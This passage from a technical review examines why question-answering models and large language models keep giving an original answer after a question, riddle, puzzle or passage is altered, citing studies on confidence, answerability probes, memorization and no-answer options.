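How many SQuAD questions can a model answer in this way? Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, gave BiDAF only the beginning of each question:

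| Part of the question | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 67.9 | 77.2 |
| First four words | 30.7 | 44.6 |
| First two words | 14.0 | 25.0 |
| First word | 7.0 | 14.9 |

The word "When" alone was enough to answer one question about the date hackers got into Sony Pictures' e-mail, because the passage contained only one date. But the low scores in the last two rows show that knowing the expected type of answer is rarely enough to answer a SQuAD question.

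Shared words narrow the choice much further. For 76.3 percent of the questions, the answer was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. BiDAF's F1 was 80.6 on these questions and 66.4 on the rest. It was only 45.2 on the 15.7 percent of questions that the researchers classed as hard using these two tests.

Feng and colleagues could reduce questions to about two words without changing the answer, yet keeping only the first two words gave an F1 of just 25.0. The results differ because input reduction chooses the most useful words for each question, and these are often not the first two. Its result therefore describes the best case for a shortened question and overstates how well the model does with two arbitrary words.

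Some other datasets make it even easier than SQuAD does to answer without reading the whole question. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on only the passage or only the question. On 14 of the 20 artificial reading tasks in bAbI, models that saw only the passage were right more than half the time. Kaushik and Lipton judged SQuAD to be better constructed. On QAngaroo, which Sugawara and colleagues also tested, BiDAF lost only 1.8 points of F1 when it saw just the first word of the query. If such shortcuts fully explained overstability, SQuAD models should show it less than many others.

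Training does little to move a model beyond a shortcut that works. For each question, the loss pushes up the score of the answer's first word with a strength of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that word. If the answer type and a few shared words bring $p$ to 0.95, the push is 0.05, compared with 0.90 when $p$ is 0.10, so learning that "Anna Brandt" also matters would barely reduce the loss. Welbl and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which every passage with a "how many" question contains a single number and a model only has to learn to pick out numbers. When they trained BERT on data like this, it did much worse on passages with several candidate answers.

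### Similar names

Place names were especially easy to swap, and Welbl and colleagues suggest this is because the names have similar vectors, so a model may have trouble telling them apart. This is plausible because earlier research had found that country names cluster together in simple word vectors, where each word has the same vector in every sentence. But BERT's vectors also depend on the surrounding words, so the names may be easier to distinguish inside the network than in the simple vectors.

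A good test would replace each name with others whose word vectors are at different distances from the original's, and check whether the model keeps its old answer more often when the new name is closer. AddSent chooses words with similar vectors, but Jia and Liang did not compare them with more distant ones.

Some of the successful swaps are hard to explain by similarity. "Robert Oppenheimer" is not much like "Fort Caroline", and "the Delhi Metro Rail Corporation Limited" is even less like "Australia", but the second swap raised BERT's confidence considerably. Similarity might explain why confidence stays about the same, but not why it rises that much. At best, it accounts for some of the failures on place names.

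### Confidence as a share of one

The softmax formula helps explain the rise in confidence. A model trained on SQuAD 1.1 can divide its probability only among spans of the passage, so its confidence measures how far the best span is ahead of the others, not whether that span answers the question.

In the first section's example, the spans "1871", "in 1871" and "1902" have total scores of 9, 7 and 6 for the original lighthouse question. Suppose changing the name in the question lowers the model's scores. The table shows two possible results, with invented numbers. The last two columns add a no-answer option to the same softmax, with a constant score of 5.

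| Case | Scores of the three spans | Probability of "1871" without a no-answer option | Probability of "1871" with one | Probability of no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 9.0, 7.0, 6.0 | 0.844 | 0.831 | 0.015 |
| Altered question, large effect | 4.0, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.899 | 0.261 | 0.710 |
| Altered question, small effect | 8.8, 6.7, 5.6 | 0.860 | 0.843 | 0.019 |

In the second row, the new name strongly affects the model's scores. The score of "1871" drops by five points, but the scores of the other spans drop even more. Without a no-answer option, confidence depends only on the differences between scores, and these have grown, so it rises from 0.844 to 0.899. The overall drop in scores reflects the model's uncertainty about the question, but the output doesn't show it.

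Rescaling the confidence afterwards does not help. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident models, divides all the scores by the same number. If that number is 2, the confidence falls from 0.844 to 0.629 on the original question and from 0.899 to 0.685 on the altered one, so the model is still more confident on the altered question, where its answer is wrong. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about their shortened questions. They also found the same weakness in models from early in training, which suggests that stopping training before the model overfits would not fix it. They addressed the problem by training the model to be uncertain about shortened questions.

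This argument explains high confidence better than it explains the unchanged answer. A model that cannot abstain must return some span, but the softmax doesn't require that span to be the old answer. The unchanged answer still needs another explanation, such as the answer type and the shared words.

### Why a no-answer option is not enough

With a no-answer option, the model handles the second row of the table correctly. The score of "1871" falls below 5, "no answer" receives a probability of 0.710, and the model abstains. This works because the spans now compete with an option that is not in the passage.

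The third row shows how the same model can still fail. The new name lowers the scores only slightly. "No answer" gains probability, from 0.015 to 0.019, but the rival spans lose more, so the confidence in "1871" rises from 0.831 to 0.843. This would count as a success in Welbl and colleagues' search. The no-answer option can help only if changing the name lowers the old span's score enough relative to the no-answer score.

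A model learns from the unanswerable questions in its training data how far to lower its scores, and it may learn shortcuts from them too, such as abstaining whenever a question contains "never". It has much less chance to learn that an unrelated name from another article makes a question unanswerable, because crowdworkers trying to write relevant questions would seldom have used such a name.

The error rates fit this account. Welbl and colleagues' small search succeeded about half as often on a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 as on one trained on SQuAD 1.1. If forced choice were the only cause, the search should almost never have succeeded on the SQuAD 2.0 model, which could abstain.

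### Confidence in an answer and answerability

The probability that an answer is right can be split into two parts:

$$P(\text{span is right}) = P(\text{passage has an answer}) \times P(\text{span is right} \mid \text{passage has an answer})$$

A model trained only on answerable questions can learn how likely an answer is to be right when the passage contains one, but its training includes no examples that would teach it how likely the passage is to contain one. Suppose the model assigns "1871" a probability of 84.4 percent, assuming there is an answer, but there is only a 30 percent chance that the passage has one. The probability that "1871" is right is then 0.844 × 0.3, or about 25 percent, but the model would still report 84.4 percent confidence.

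A large language model can write that a question has no answer, so it could in principle take both terms into account. In practice, its confidence seems to have much the same gap. A model may even contain information that a question is unanswerable and still answer it.

### Signals inside the model

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) looked inside three language models with 11 to 30 billion parameters for information about whether a question is answerable. They gave the models passages and questions, and recorded the hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network, when each model produced the first word of its reply. They then trained a linear classifier to predict answerability from a weighted sum of these numbers, using only 800 training examples per dataset.

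The table shows how well the models' replies and the classifier identified unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. The scores are F1, here computed over questions instead of words:

| Model | Replies to an ordinary prompt | Replies to a prompt that mentions unanswerable questions | Classifier, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 |
| Flan-UL2, 20 billion | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 |
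| OPT-IML, 30 billion | 43.9 | 85.4 | 82.8 |

With the ordinary prompt, the models answered most of the unanswerable questions, but the classifier, using the same hidden states, identified many of them as unanswerable. Given only the word vectors that enter the network, it scored between 39 and 48, no better than guessing. The information that a question has no answer therefore arises as the network processes the question and passage together.

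When the prompt mentioned unanswerable questions, the replies did slightly better than the classifier on SQuAD 2.0, but F1 on answerable questions fell by an average of 8.3 points across the study's three datasets. The classifier barely improved with this prompt, which suggests that the instruction mainly affected how the models used information they already had.

A classifier can also pick up information that doesn't influence the model's reply. To test whether this information did, Slobodkin and colleagues removed from Flan-UL2's hidden state everything a linear classifier could use to judge answerability. The model's F1 score for identifying unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, while its F1 on answerable questions fell only from 94.1 to 91.8. So the model did use the information, but not enough to abstain reliably. When it failed to abstain, abstaining was often among its next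 most probable replies. Counting a success if any of the three most probable replies abstained raised the original F1 on unanswerable questions from 50.1 to 65.4.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used a simpler method on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 12 billion. They subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones:

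$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{unanswerable}} - \bar{h}_{\text{answerable}}$$

The result is a direction $v$ in the space of hidden states. To judge a new question, one measures how far its hidden state lies along $v$ and compares that value with a threshold.

On the dataset used to find the direction, this method identified 83.6 percent of unanswerable questions for Llama and 81.9 percent for Gemma. A trained classifier identified about 87 percent for each. On other datasets, the classifier's figure dropped by an average of 30.2 points, compared with 7.4 for the direction. The direction therefore seems to capture something more general than the peculiarities of one dataset.

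Lavi and colleagues also changed how often the models abstained by moving the hidden state along the direction. Moving it toward "unanswerable" made them abstain on 96.8 percent of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2 percent of answerable ones. Moving it the other way reduced abstention to 19.4 percent on unanswerable questions and 2.0 percent on answerable ones. This shows that the direction affects the decision to abstain, which is not very surprising, since the researchers had chosen it from many candidates for how strongly it made the model say "unanswerable". The intervention did not make the models better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

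The test questions are also not ideal for studying overstability. In two of the datasets that both studies used, the unanswerable examples came from replacing the right paragraph with a similar one. A paragraph about something slightly different may be easier to detect than one changed name in a question. SQuAD 2.0 fits the problem better, but neither study compared the hidden state for an original question with the hidden state for its altered version.

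### Comparing the two signals

In the preprint *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) compared answer confidence and hidden states on the same questions for five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the models received 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from SelfAware. This dataset has no passages, and its unanswerable questions are often subjective or philosophical.

For each question, Wagner recorded the average log-probability of the words in the answer and the model's uncertainty about the first word. He trained a simple classifier on these two measures of confidence and another on the hidden state before the answer began. Each had to predict whether the answer was right and, separately, whether the question was answerable. The scores below are the probability that a signal ranks a random pair of examples in the correct order, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

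| Signal | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Confidence predicted moderately well whether an attempted answer was right, but poorly whether the question had an answer. In Gemma 2, average confidence on a standardized scale was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers to answerable questions and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. The last two averages were statistically indistinguishable. The hidden-state score for answerability averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 for the same three groups, so it differed little between right and wrong answers to answerable questions but was much lower for unanswerable ones.

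The near-perfect scores in the table are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that saw only which words a question contained, and used nothing from a model, reached 0.87. It could do this because the answerable and unanswerable questions in SelfAware come from different sources and cover different topics. Wagner acknowledges this and repeats the test on 1,000 forum questions from *CREPE*, half of them with false presuppositions, where the wording is much less predictive of the label.

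On these questions, the word-only classifier scored 0.59, the hidden-state classifier 0.69 to 0.73, and a direction computed with Lavi and colleagues' method 0.74 to 0.78. Answer confidence scored only 0.50 to 0.58, so the models were about as confident on questions with a false assumption as on those without one. The internal signal is real but moderate, and much of its apparent strength on SelfAware came from the dataset.

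Another of Wagner's tests is closer to a changed question because it varies only the entity, in questions about topics such as countries' capitals and official languages. The internal signals separated known from unknown cases with scores of 0.80 to 1.00, while the output scored 0.42 to 0.55. But when the questions named invented countries, Gemma 2's answer confidence reached a score of 0.90, apparently because the model was less confident about unfamiliar names. Confidence can therefore reflect some changes of name, but it seems least useful when the new name is real and the model can produce a fluent answer.

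The distinction between confidence and answerability matters for deciding when a model should abstain. Wagner tried to limit Llama 3.1 to answering at most 15 percent of unanswerable questions and at most half of those it would get wrong. Of the 16 test questions it would get right, the model could answer about 5 with a threshold on confidence alone and 12 with separate thresholds for confidence and answerability. The sample is very small, and a single score learned from both signals did slightly better, so the result supports using both signals more than it supports any particular way of combining them.

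A model told to check the question still needs a signal that distinguishes good questions from bad ones. When Wagner asked Llama 3.1 to point out any false assumptions in the forum questions, it objected to 74 percent of those that had one and 57 percent of those that did not. Giving this instruction only for the 35 percent of questions that looked most doubtful from the hidden state lowered the figures to 42 and 14 percent. Giving it for the same number of questions chosen at random lowered them to 26 and 20 percent. Selecting questions by hidden state missed more false assumptions than giving the instruction every time, but raised far fewer false objections.

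## Altered questions put to large language models

A large language model can decline to answer, but it may still repeat an old answer after the question has changed. *LASTINGBENCH* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite questions so that they contradicted the originals. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, still gave the original answer to 40 percent of the rewritten questions in one dataset.

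The main suspected cause of overstability in extractive reading models was poor use of the question. Large language models may also give the original answer because they learned it in training, together with the question's original wording.

### Questions that contradict the originals

Fang and colleagues used HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents, and left the documents unchanged. Some of the rewritten questions could not be answered from the documents, so models were allowed to reply "I don't know". The score was the share of replies that exactly matched the answer to the original question, so a lower score was better.

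The table gives the results in percent, along with each model's exact match on the original questions, with and without the documents.

| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Old answer to the contradictory question | Original questions answered correctly without documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 40 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65 | 37 | 27 |
| Phi-4 | 57 | 34 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 29 | 26 |
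| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 21 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64 | 19 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 18 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71 | 13 | 39 |

The share of old answers understates the failure because its denominator includes questions that the model originally got wrong. Dividing that share by the share of correct original answers suggests that Claude 3 Haiku kept about two-thirds of its correct answers, GPT-4o about a quarter and DeepSeek-V3 a little under a fifth. Old answers were less common on a second dataset, MultiFieldQA-en, which has one long document per question. They ranged from 2 percent for GPT-4o to 20 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

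These estimates assume that the old answer was wrong for every rewritten question, but an automatic rewriter will sometimes fail to change the answer. If GPT-4o failed on a tenth of the questions, even a perfect reader would be marked wrong about 10 percent of the time. Faulty rewrites could then explain most of DeepSeek-V3's 13 percent, but Claude 3 Haiku's 40 percent would still be a clear failure.

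### Neglect and recall

Fang and colleagues attribute the unchanged answers to memorization. But the documents still contained the old answer, so a model could also have missed the change in the question and copied the answer from the text.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one of the originals, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket, because the last person took the basket with the egg in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left over and there is nothing to explain. A model might still answer that the last person took the basket.

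One explanation is neglect, in which the word "five" has too little effect on the model's calculations, so the model treats the riddle as if six people had taken eggs. The basket is a good answer to that riddle, and the model could have worked out the trick from the misread question without having seen the riddle before. Neglect would be the same fault as BERT's in the Fort Caroline example.

The other explanation is that the model recalls a memorized answer. The riddle appeared many times in the training data, nearly always followed by the answer about the basket, so the eggs, the basket and the closing question are enough to make that answer the most probable. The model may well have encoded the fact that five people took eggs, but this influences the reply less than the memorized answer does.

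Both explanations lead to the same wrong answer, so the altered riddle alone cannot tell them apart. They differ in what they predict for other tests:

| Test | If the cause is neglect | If the cause is recall |
|---|---|---|
| Put the altered riddle in a new setting, with eight pears and seven children | A similar mistake | A correct answer |
| Ask the model to complete the original riddle from its opening words | No connection with mistakes on the altered version | More mistakes on riddles that the model can complete |
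| Reword the original riddle without changing its meaning | Little change | Fewer correct answers |
| For a question about a passage, edit the passage so that another answer is correct | The new answer | The old answer |

None of these tests is decisive alone. A model can give the right answer to a riddle without being able to reproduce the riddle's wording, and rewording can make a question easier or harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

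The HotpotQA results suggest that recall is not the whole explanation. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 could answer the most questions without the documents, so they had the most answers to recall, but they repeated the old answer least often. Stronger models presumably also read more carefully, which could hide an effect of recall. A better check would be whether each model repeated the old answer mainly on questions it could answer without the documents. Even then, a model that answers correctly without the documents may know the fact without having memorized the dataset.

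### Riddles without their trick

Fascendini and colleagues asked nine models all 60 riddles, ten times each, and requested one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the replies, and its scores closely matched those of a person who scored 240 of them. The researchers also gave 100 adults at Princeton University six riddles each, three original and three altered, with no time limit.

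In the recall test, each model received the first 40 percent of the words of each original riddle and had to continue it word for word. The cutoff was 40 percent because the first 20 percent often did not identify the riddle, and after 60 percent there was often little left but a stock ending such as "How is that possible?" The last column shows how many of the riddles each model completed almost exactly.

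| Solver | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Originals completed almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
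| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | Not tested |

On average, the models solved 84.9 percent of the original riddles and 50.7 percent of the altered ones, although the altered ones should be much easier. People solved more of the altered riddles than the originals.

The completion test suggests that recall is part of the explanation. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for originals and by 0.76 for altered riddles. If a model had a 50 percent chance of solving an altered riddle, that increase would lower the chance to about 43 percent.

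That is a fairly modest effect. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3.5 could complete very few of the riddles from memory but still failed on about half of the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete the same number as each other, but Gemini solved 86.0 percent of the altered riddles and Claude 34.6 percent. So a model can memorize a riddle and still notice a change to it.

Fascendini and colleagues think that the style of the question also matters. "How is that possible?" suggests a trick, so a model may look for one even if it doesn't remember the original riddle and has noticed the altered word. The models got 49.3 percent of the altered riddles wrong, and 90.8 percent of those wrong answers relied on a trick or an unusual interpretation. Some of these may have been new tricks rather than the old answer, in which case they weren't caused by overstability. If overstable answers always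 relied on a trick or an unusual interpretation, they made up at most about 45 percent of all answers to the altered riddles.

An old answer can also remain defensible after a riddle is altered. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. The researchers accepted the reply that he rode a horse called Sunday and left on Monday because it fits the facts, though it is a strange explanation for a one-night stay. They also scored the replies against a single intended answer for each riddle, and all nine models still did much worse on the altered riddles.

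People also looked for a trick that wasn't there in 11.6 percent of their answers to altered riddles, and they got about a fifth of those riddles wrong. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because Fascendini and colleagues excluded eight answers from participants who already knew the riddle, which removed some cases in which memory could have interfered. Testing whether people have the same weakness would require giving altered riddles to people who know the originals well.

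### The same logic in a new setting

Researchers can test for recall more directly by keeping a puzzle's logic and changing its setting. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. For 64 of these easy puzzles, they also wrote a version with the same logic but a different setting and vocabulary.

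One of the original questions is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. Could they all end up the same color? They could not. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the other by two, which shifts all three remainders on division by 3 by the same amount. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2, so they always differ. If all the chameleons were the same color, the other two counts would both be zero and their remainders would be equal.

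The altered puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow ones can now pair off, and every chameleon ends up maroon. In the new setting, 31 Spurs fans and 31 Arsenal fans pair off in the same way and all become Chelsea fans.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the nine models. The other two followed the same pattern as most of the seven.

| Model | Original puzzle | Altered puzzle | Altered puzzle in a new setting |
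|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better in the new setting. This is good evidence for recall, because a model that could not follow the simple logic or habitually overlooked numbers should have done just as badly there. GPT-4o lost 25 points when the puzzle changed and regained 19 when the setting changed too, but o1 regained only 9 of the 27 points it lost. Neglect might explain some of the remaining loss, but a new setting can also resemble the original closely enough that the model still recalls the old solution.

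The smaller differences are not reliable. Each puzzle is worth about 1.6 points, so o3's gain of 5 points in the new setting comes from only three puzzles. The researchers used o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the new versions. People checked them, but the wording may still have suited those two models.

Four people also read eight models' solutions to all 97 altered puzzles, looking for material that belonged only to the original puzzles. GPT-4o gave a wrong answer with almost exactly the original's solution on 31 puzzles (32%), o1 on 22 (23%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 20 (21%). These counts measure overstability more closely than the accuracy scores do, because they exclude other mistakes.

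A correct final answer can also be misleading, because a test that checks only the answer would count it as a success regardless of how the model reached it. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it did so by repeating the remainder argument and finding that it no longer ruled anything out. It never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair off.

### One changed number, and paraphrases

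Arithmetic problems avoid the disputes over what counts as a good answer to a riddle. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed one number in school mathematics problems to change the answer. They tested three reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Such models write out a long series of steps before they answer, but the researchers could also make them answer at once.

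They used only problems that a model had already solved in at least one of ten attempts without writing any steps. A model that answers immediately may have calculated the result internally, or it may remember it, so these are the problems on which recall is most plausible. They also paraphrased each problem without changing its numbers or its meaning. For the largest model, the results in English were:

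| Test | Without written steps | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| One number changed: old answer returned | 32% | 20% |
| Problem paraphrased: correct answer returned | 81% | 99% |

The model gave the old answer fairly often, but the first row overstates how often that answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of the edits left the correct answer unchanged. If the model solved all of those, then without written steps it wrongly gave the old answer on about 24 percent of the remaining problems ((0.32 − 0.10) / 0.90), and with them on 11 percent. The score also counts a problem if any of ten attempts gives the old answer, so the rate for a single attempt must be lower.

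The paraphrases provide little evidence that the model depended on the original wording. Without written steps, it solved 81 percent of them. The researchers had chosen only problems the model had solved before, and some of those successes were probably luck, so it might have scored below 100 percent on a second try even with the original wording. Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models memorized some answers but calculated most of them.

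Without written steps, the largest model gave the original problem's answer for 27 percent of the altered problems in French and 47 percent in Japanese.

Paraphrase controls can be hard to interpret. Fang and colleagues found that rewording questions from the 2WikiMQA dataset lowered Qwen3-8B's exact-match score from 83 to 50 percent, which they take as a sign of memorization. But Phi-4's score rose from 63 to 80 percent on the same test. Memorizing the original wording cannot explain an improvement, so the rewording must have affected something else, such as how clear the questions were or how the models phrased their answers. Some of Qwen3-8B's loss may have a similar cause.

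*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tests exam questions with an ordinary paraphrase and a more demanding control that replaces the main names with descriptions, such as identifying a person by an event associated with them. This removes the words most likely to trigger a memorized answer, but it also requires the model to work out who or what is being described, so a lower score might just reflect that extra step.

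### Editing the passage

Another way to separate the two causes is to change the passage instead of the question. The question then contains no change for a model to overlook, but a model that relies on memory will give an answer that is now wrong.

In the second part of their study, Fang and colleagues used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to pick out questions that it seemed to answer from memory or that misled it when reworded. These made up 71 percent of the HotpotQA questions. They then rewrote the supporting text for these questions so that it contradicted the original facts. In their example, "Mars" replaces "Dubai". DeepSeek-V3's performance on HotpotQA fell by 30 percent and Claude 3 Haiku's by 27 percent.

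The new text may also have been implausible or confusing to the models. Scores fell less when the researchers replaced the facts with random alternatives instead of ones chosen to conflict strongly with the models' prior knowledge. This is consistent with the models answering from memory, since prior knowledge should interfere more when the conflict is stronger, but a strong conflict is also more likely to make the passage strange.

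On the contradictory questions, DeepSeek-V3 was the best of the eight models at detecting that a question had changed, but it had the largest drop on HotpotQA when the passage changed. Its main weakness therefore seems to be relying on what it learned in training, and misreading the question seems to be a much smaller problem.

### Removing a necessary clue

The altered riddles and arithmetic problems above all have answers. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) tested whether models abstain when a deletion removes information needed to answer. It used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives an average of 16 examples in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver must translate new phrases. The questions stay the same, so the test measures whether a model detects a change in its source.

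For each example $j$, they counted the questions that would lose a necessary word if that example disappeared:

$$D_Q(j) = \text{number of questions that need a word found only in example } j$$

A question "needs" a word if the word appears in the question or its official answer. In one puzzle, the Pali word *hoti* ("is") appears in only one example, and two questions need it, so that example has a score of 2. Majmudar and Filatova deleted the example with the highest score in each puzzle. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, this left at least one question without a word it needed. For comparison, they also deleted an example at random.

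The models were told to use only the examples and to write "N/A" for any question that could not be answered. GPT-5.4 never abstained because of a deletion, and Gemini 3 Flash did so on two puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 11 puzzles after the targeted deletion and on 10 after the random one, so its abstentions did not depend much on whether the missing example mattered.

The models' scores fell only slightly. GPT-5.4 went from 42.5 to 40.6 percent exact match, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 31.3 to 29.3 and Gemini 3 Flash from 73.0 to 66.2. These small drops are unsurprising because the deletion often affects only a few of a puzzle's questions. The average is therefore weak evidence of whether models answered the damaged questions correctly.

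Majmudar and Filatova also showed Gemini the original puzzle with its answers and asked whether the reduced version was still solvable. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as high on a reduced version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70 to 90 percent. Each model attempted each version only once, so some of these gains may be due to chance. Equal scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the reduction may not have affected most of the questions.

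The label "unsolvable" depends on matching whole words. A solver translating a sentence that contains *hoti* might guess from the rest of the sentence that it means "is". A related form of a missing word may also appear in another example, and a model may already know some Pali without having seen this puzzle. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that their test does not separate recall from these other possibilities. The test shows quite clearly that the models seldom abstained, but it does not show why their answers were sometimes right.

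One dataset in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), as Majmudar and Filatova describe it, deletes the whole context of a mathematics problem and keeps only the question. This ensures that information is missing, but it does not test whether a model notices a small change. The subtitle of *AbstentionBench*, "Reasoning LLMs fail on unanswerable questions", states its broader finding.

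Training may partly explain why models tend to answer rather than abstain. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that when a model is rewarded only for succeeding, even a guess that is unlikely to be right is better than declining to answer. Wagner's experiments suggested that a model can also be confident in an answer without having assessed whether the question has one.

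### Models that notice the change

There is considerable evidence that some models handle altered questions well, especially when a new answer exists. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the human participants on the altered riddles. It used a trick interpretation on about 3 percent of them, compared with 78 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 68 percent for GPT-5.4. On the 64 altered puzzles that also had a version in a new setting, o3 did slightly better than on the originals.

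Malek and colleagues found that newer models and reasoning models generally did better on altered puzzles. Across all 97 puzzles, GPT-4o's score fell from 75.3 percent on the originals to 19.6 percent on the altered versions, while o3's fell from 87.6 to 74.2 percent. The full set includes puzzles that ask for a strategy or an explanation, which may be why o3's score fell there but not on the 64 puzzles with simple answers.

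Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found a similar difference on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. They kept the form of each puzzle but changed its details so that the answer was different. Three people scored the answers:

| Model | Altered puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% |
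| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | 29.5% |

GPT-4o failed 48 puzzles that o3 solved, and solved only 3 that o3 failed. Because these are different models, o3's written reasoning may not account for the whole gap. The mathematics problems provide a cleaner comparison, because there the same model gave the old answer less often when it wrote out its steps. Writing out steps lets a model use the changed number in a calculation before it answers.

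The scores on the altered puzzles probably understate the models' ability somewhat, because some of the puzzles are dubious. In one, a dog crosses a river without using the bridge and without getting "a single fur wet". The classic answer is that the river was frozen, but the altered puzzle takes place on a hot, rainy day. A later version asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. A solver who picks the frozen river may have ignored the weather, or may just doubt that a bald dog swimming across counts as not getting wet.

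Prompts that forbid outside knowledge and assumptions about missing information can help a little. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried such prompts on five smaller models, accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. The most accurate of the five, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, went from 49.7 to 56.4 percent.

The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released before July 2026. Fascendini and colleagues report running every model without an extended reasoning mode, so GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 might do considerably better on the altered riddles if allowed to reason before answering.

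## Adding a no-answer option to the model

Without a no-answer option, an extractive reading model has to return a span. Starting in 2017, researchers added a "no answer" output that competes with the spans. The early designs differ mainly in how they score this output.

### A learned constant

*Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to collect facts for a database by having a model answer questions such as "Who is Angela Merkel married to?" from single sentences. Most sentences about Merkel do not mention her husband, so a model that always answers would add many errors to the database.

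They took BiDAF and added one number, $\beta$, which training adjusts along with the other parameters. It works like an imaginary extra word in the passage whose start score and end score are both $\beta$. With $a_k$ and $b_l$ as the start and end scores of the real words, the probability of no answer is

$$P(\text{none}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + \sum_k e^{a_k}} \cdot \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + \sum_l e^{b_l}}$$

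The model abstains if the no-answer probability is higher than the probability of the best span. Both probabilities have the same denominators, so the model abstains when $2\beta$ is greater than the span's score $a_i + b_j$. The learned number $\beta$ therefore sets the same minimum score for an answer to every question. Adding 100 to every span's score would not change the original BiDAF's predictions, but it would make this model answer everything, so training has to make the size of the scores meaningful.

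To train the model, Levy and colleagues made over two million unanswerable examples by pairing a question about one fact with a sentence that states a different fact about the same person or thing. Most of these were easy, since only 14 of the 40 they examined contained a wrong answer of the right type. For example, a question might ask whom John McCain married when the sentence names Sarah Palin as his running mate. The model wrongly gave an answer for 2 of those 14 examples and 1 of the other 26.

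### A score that depends on the question

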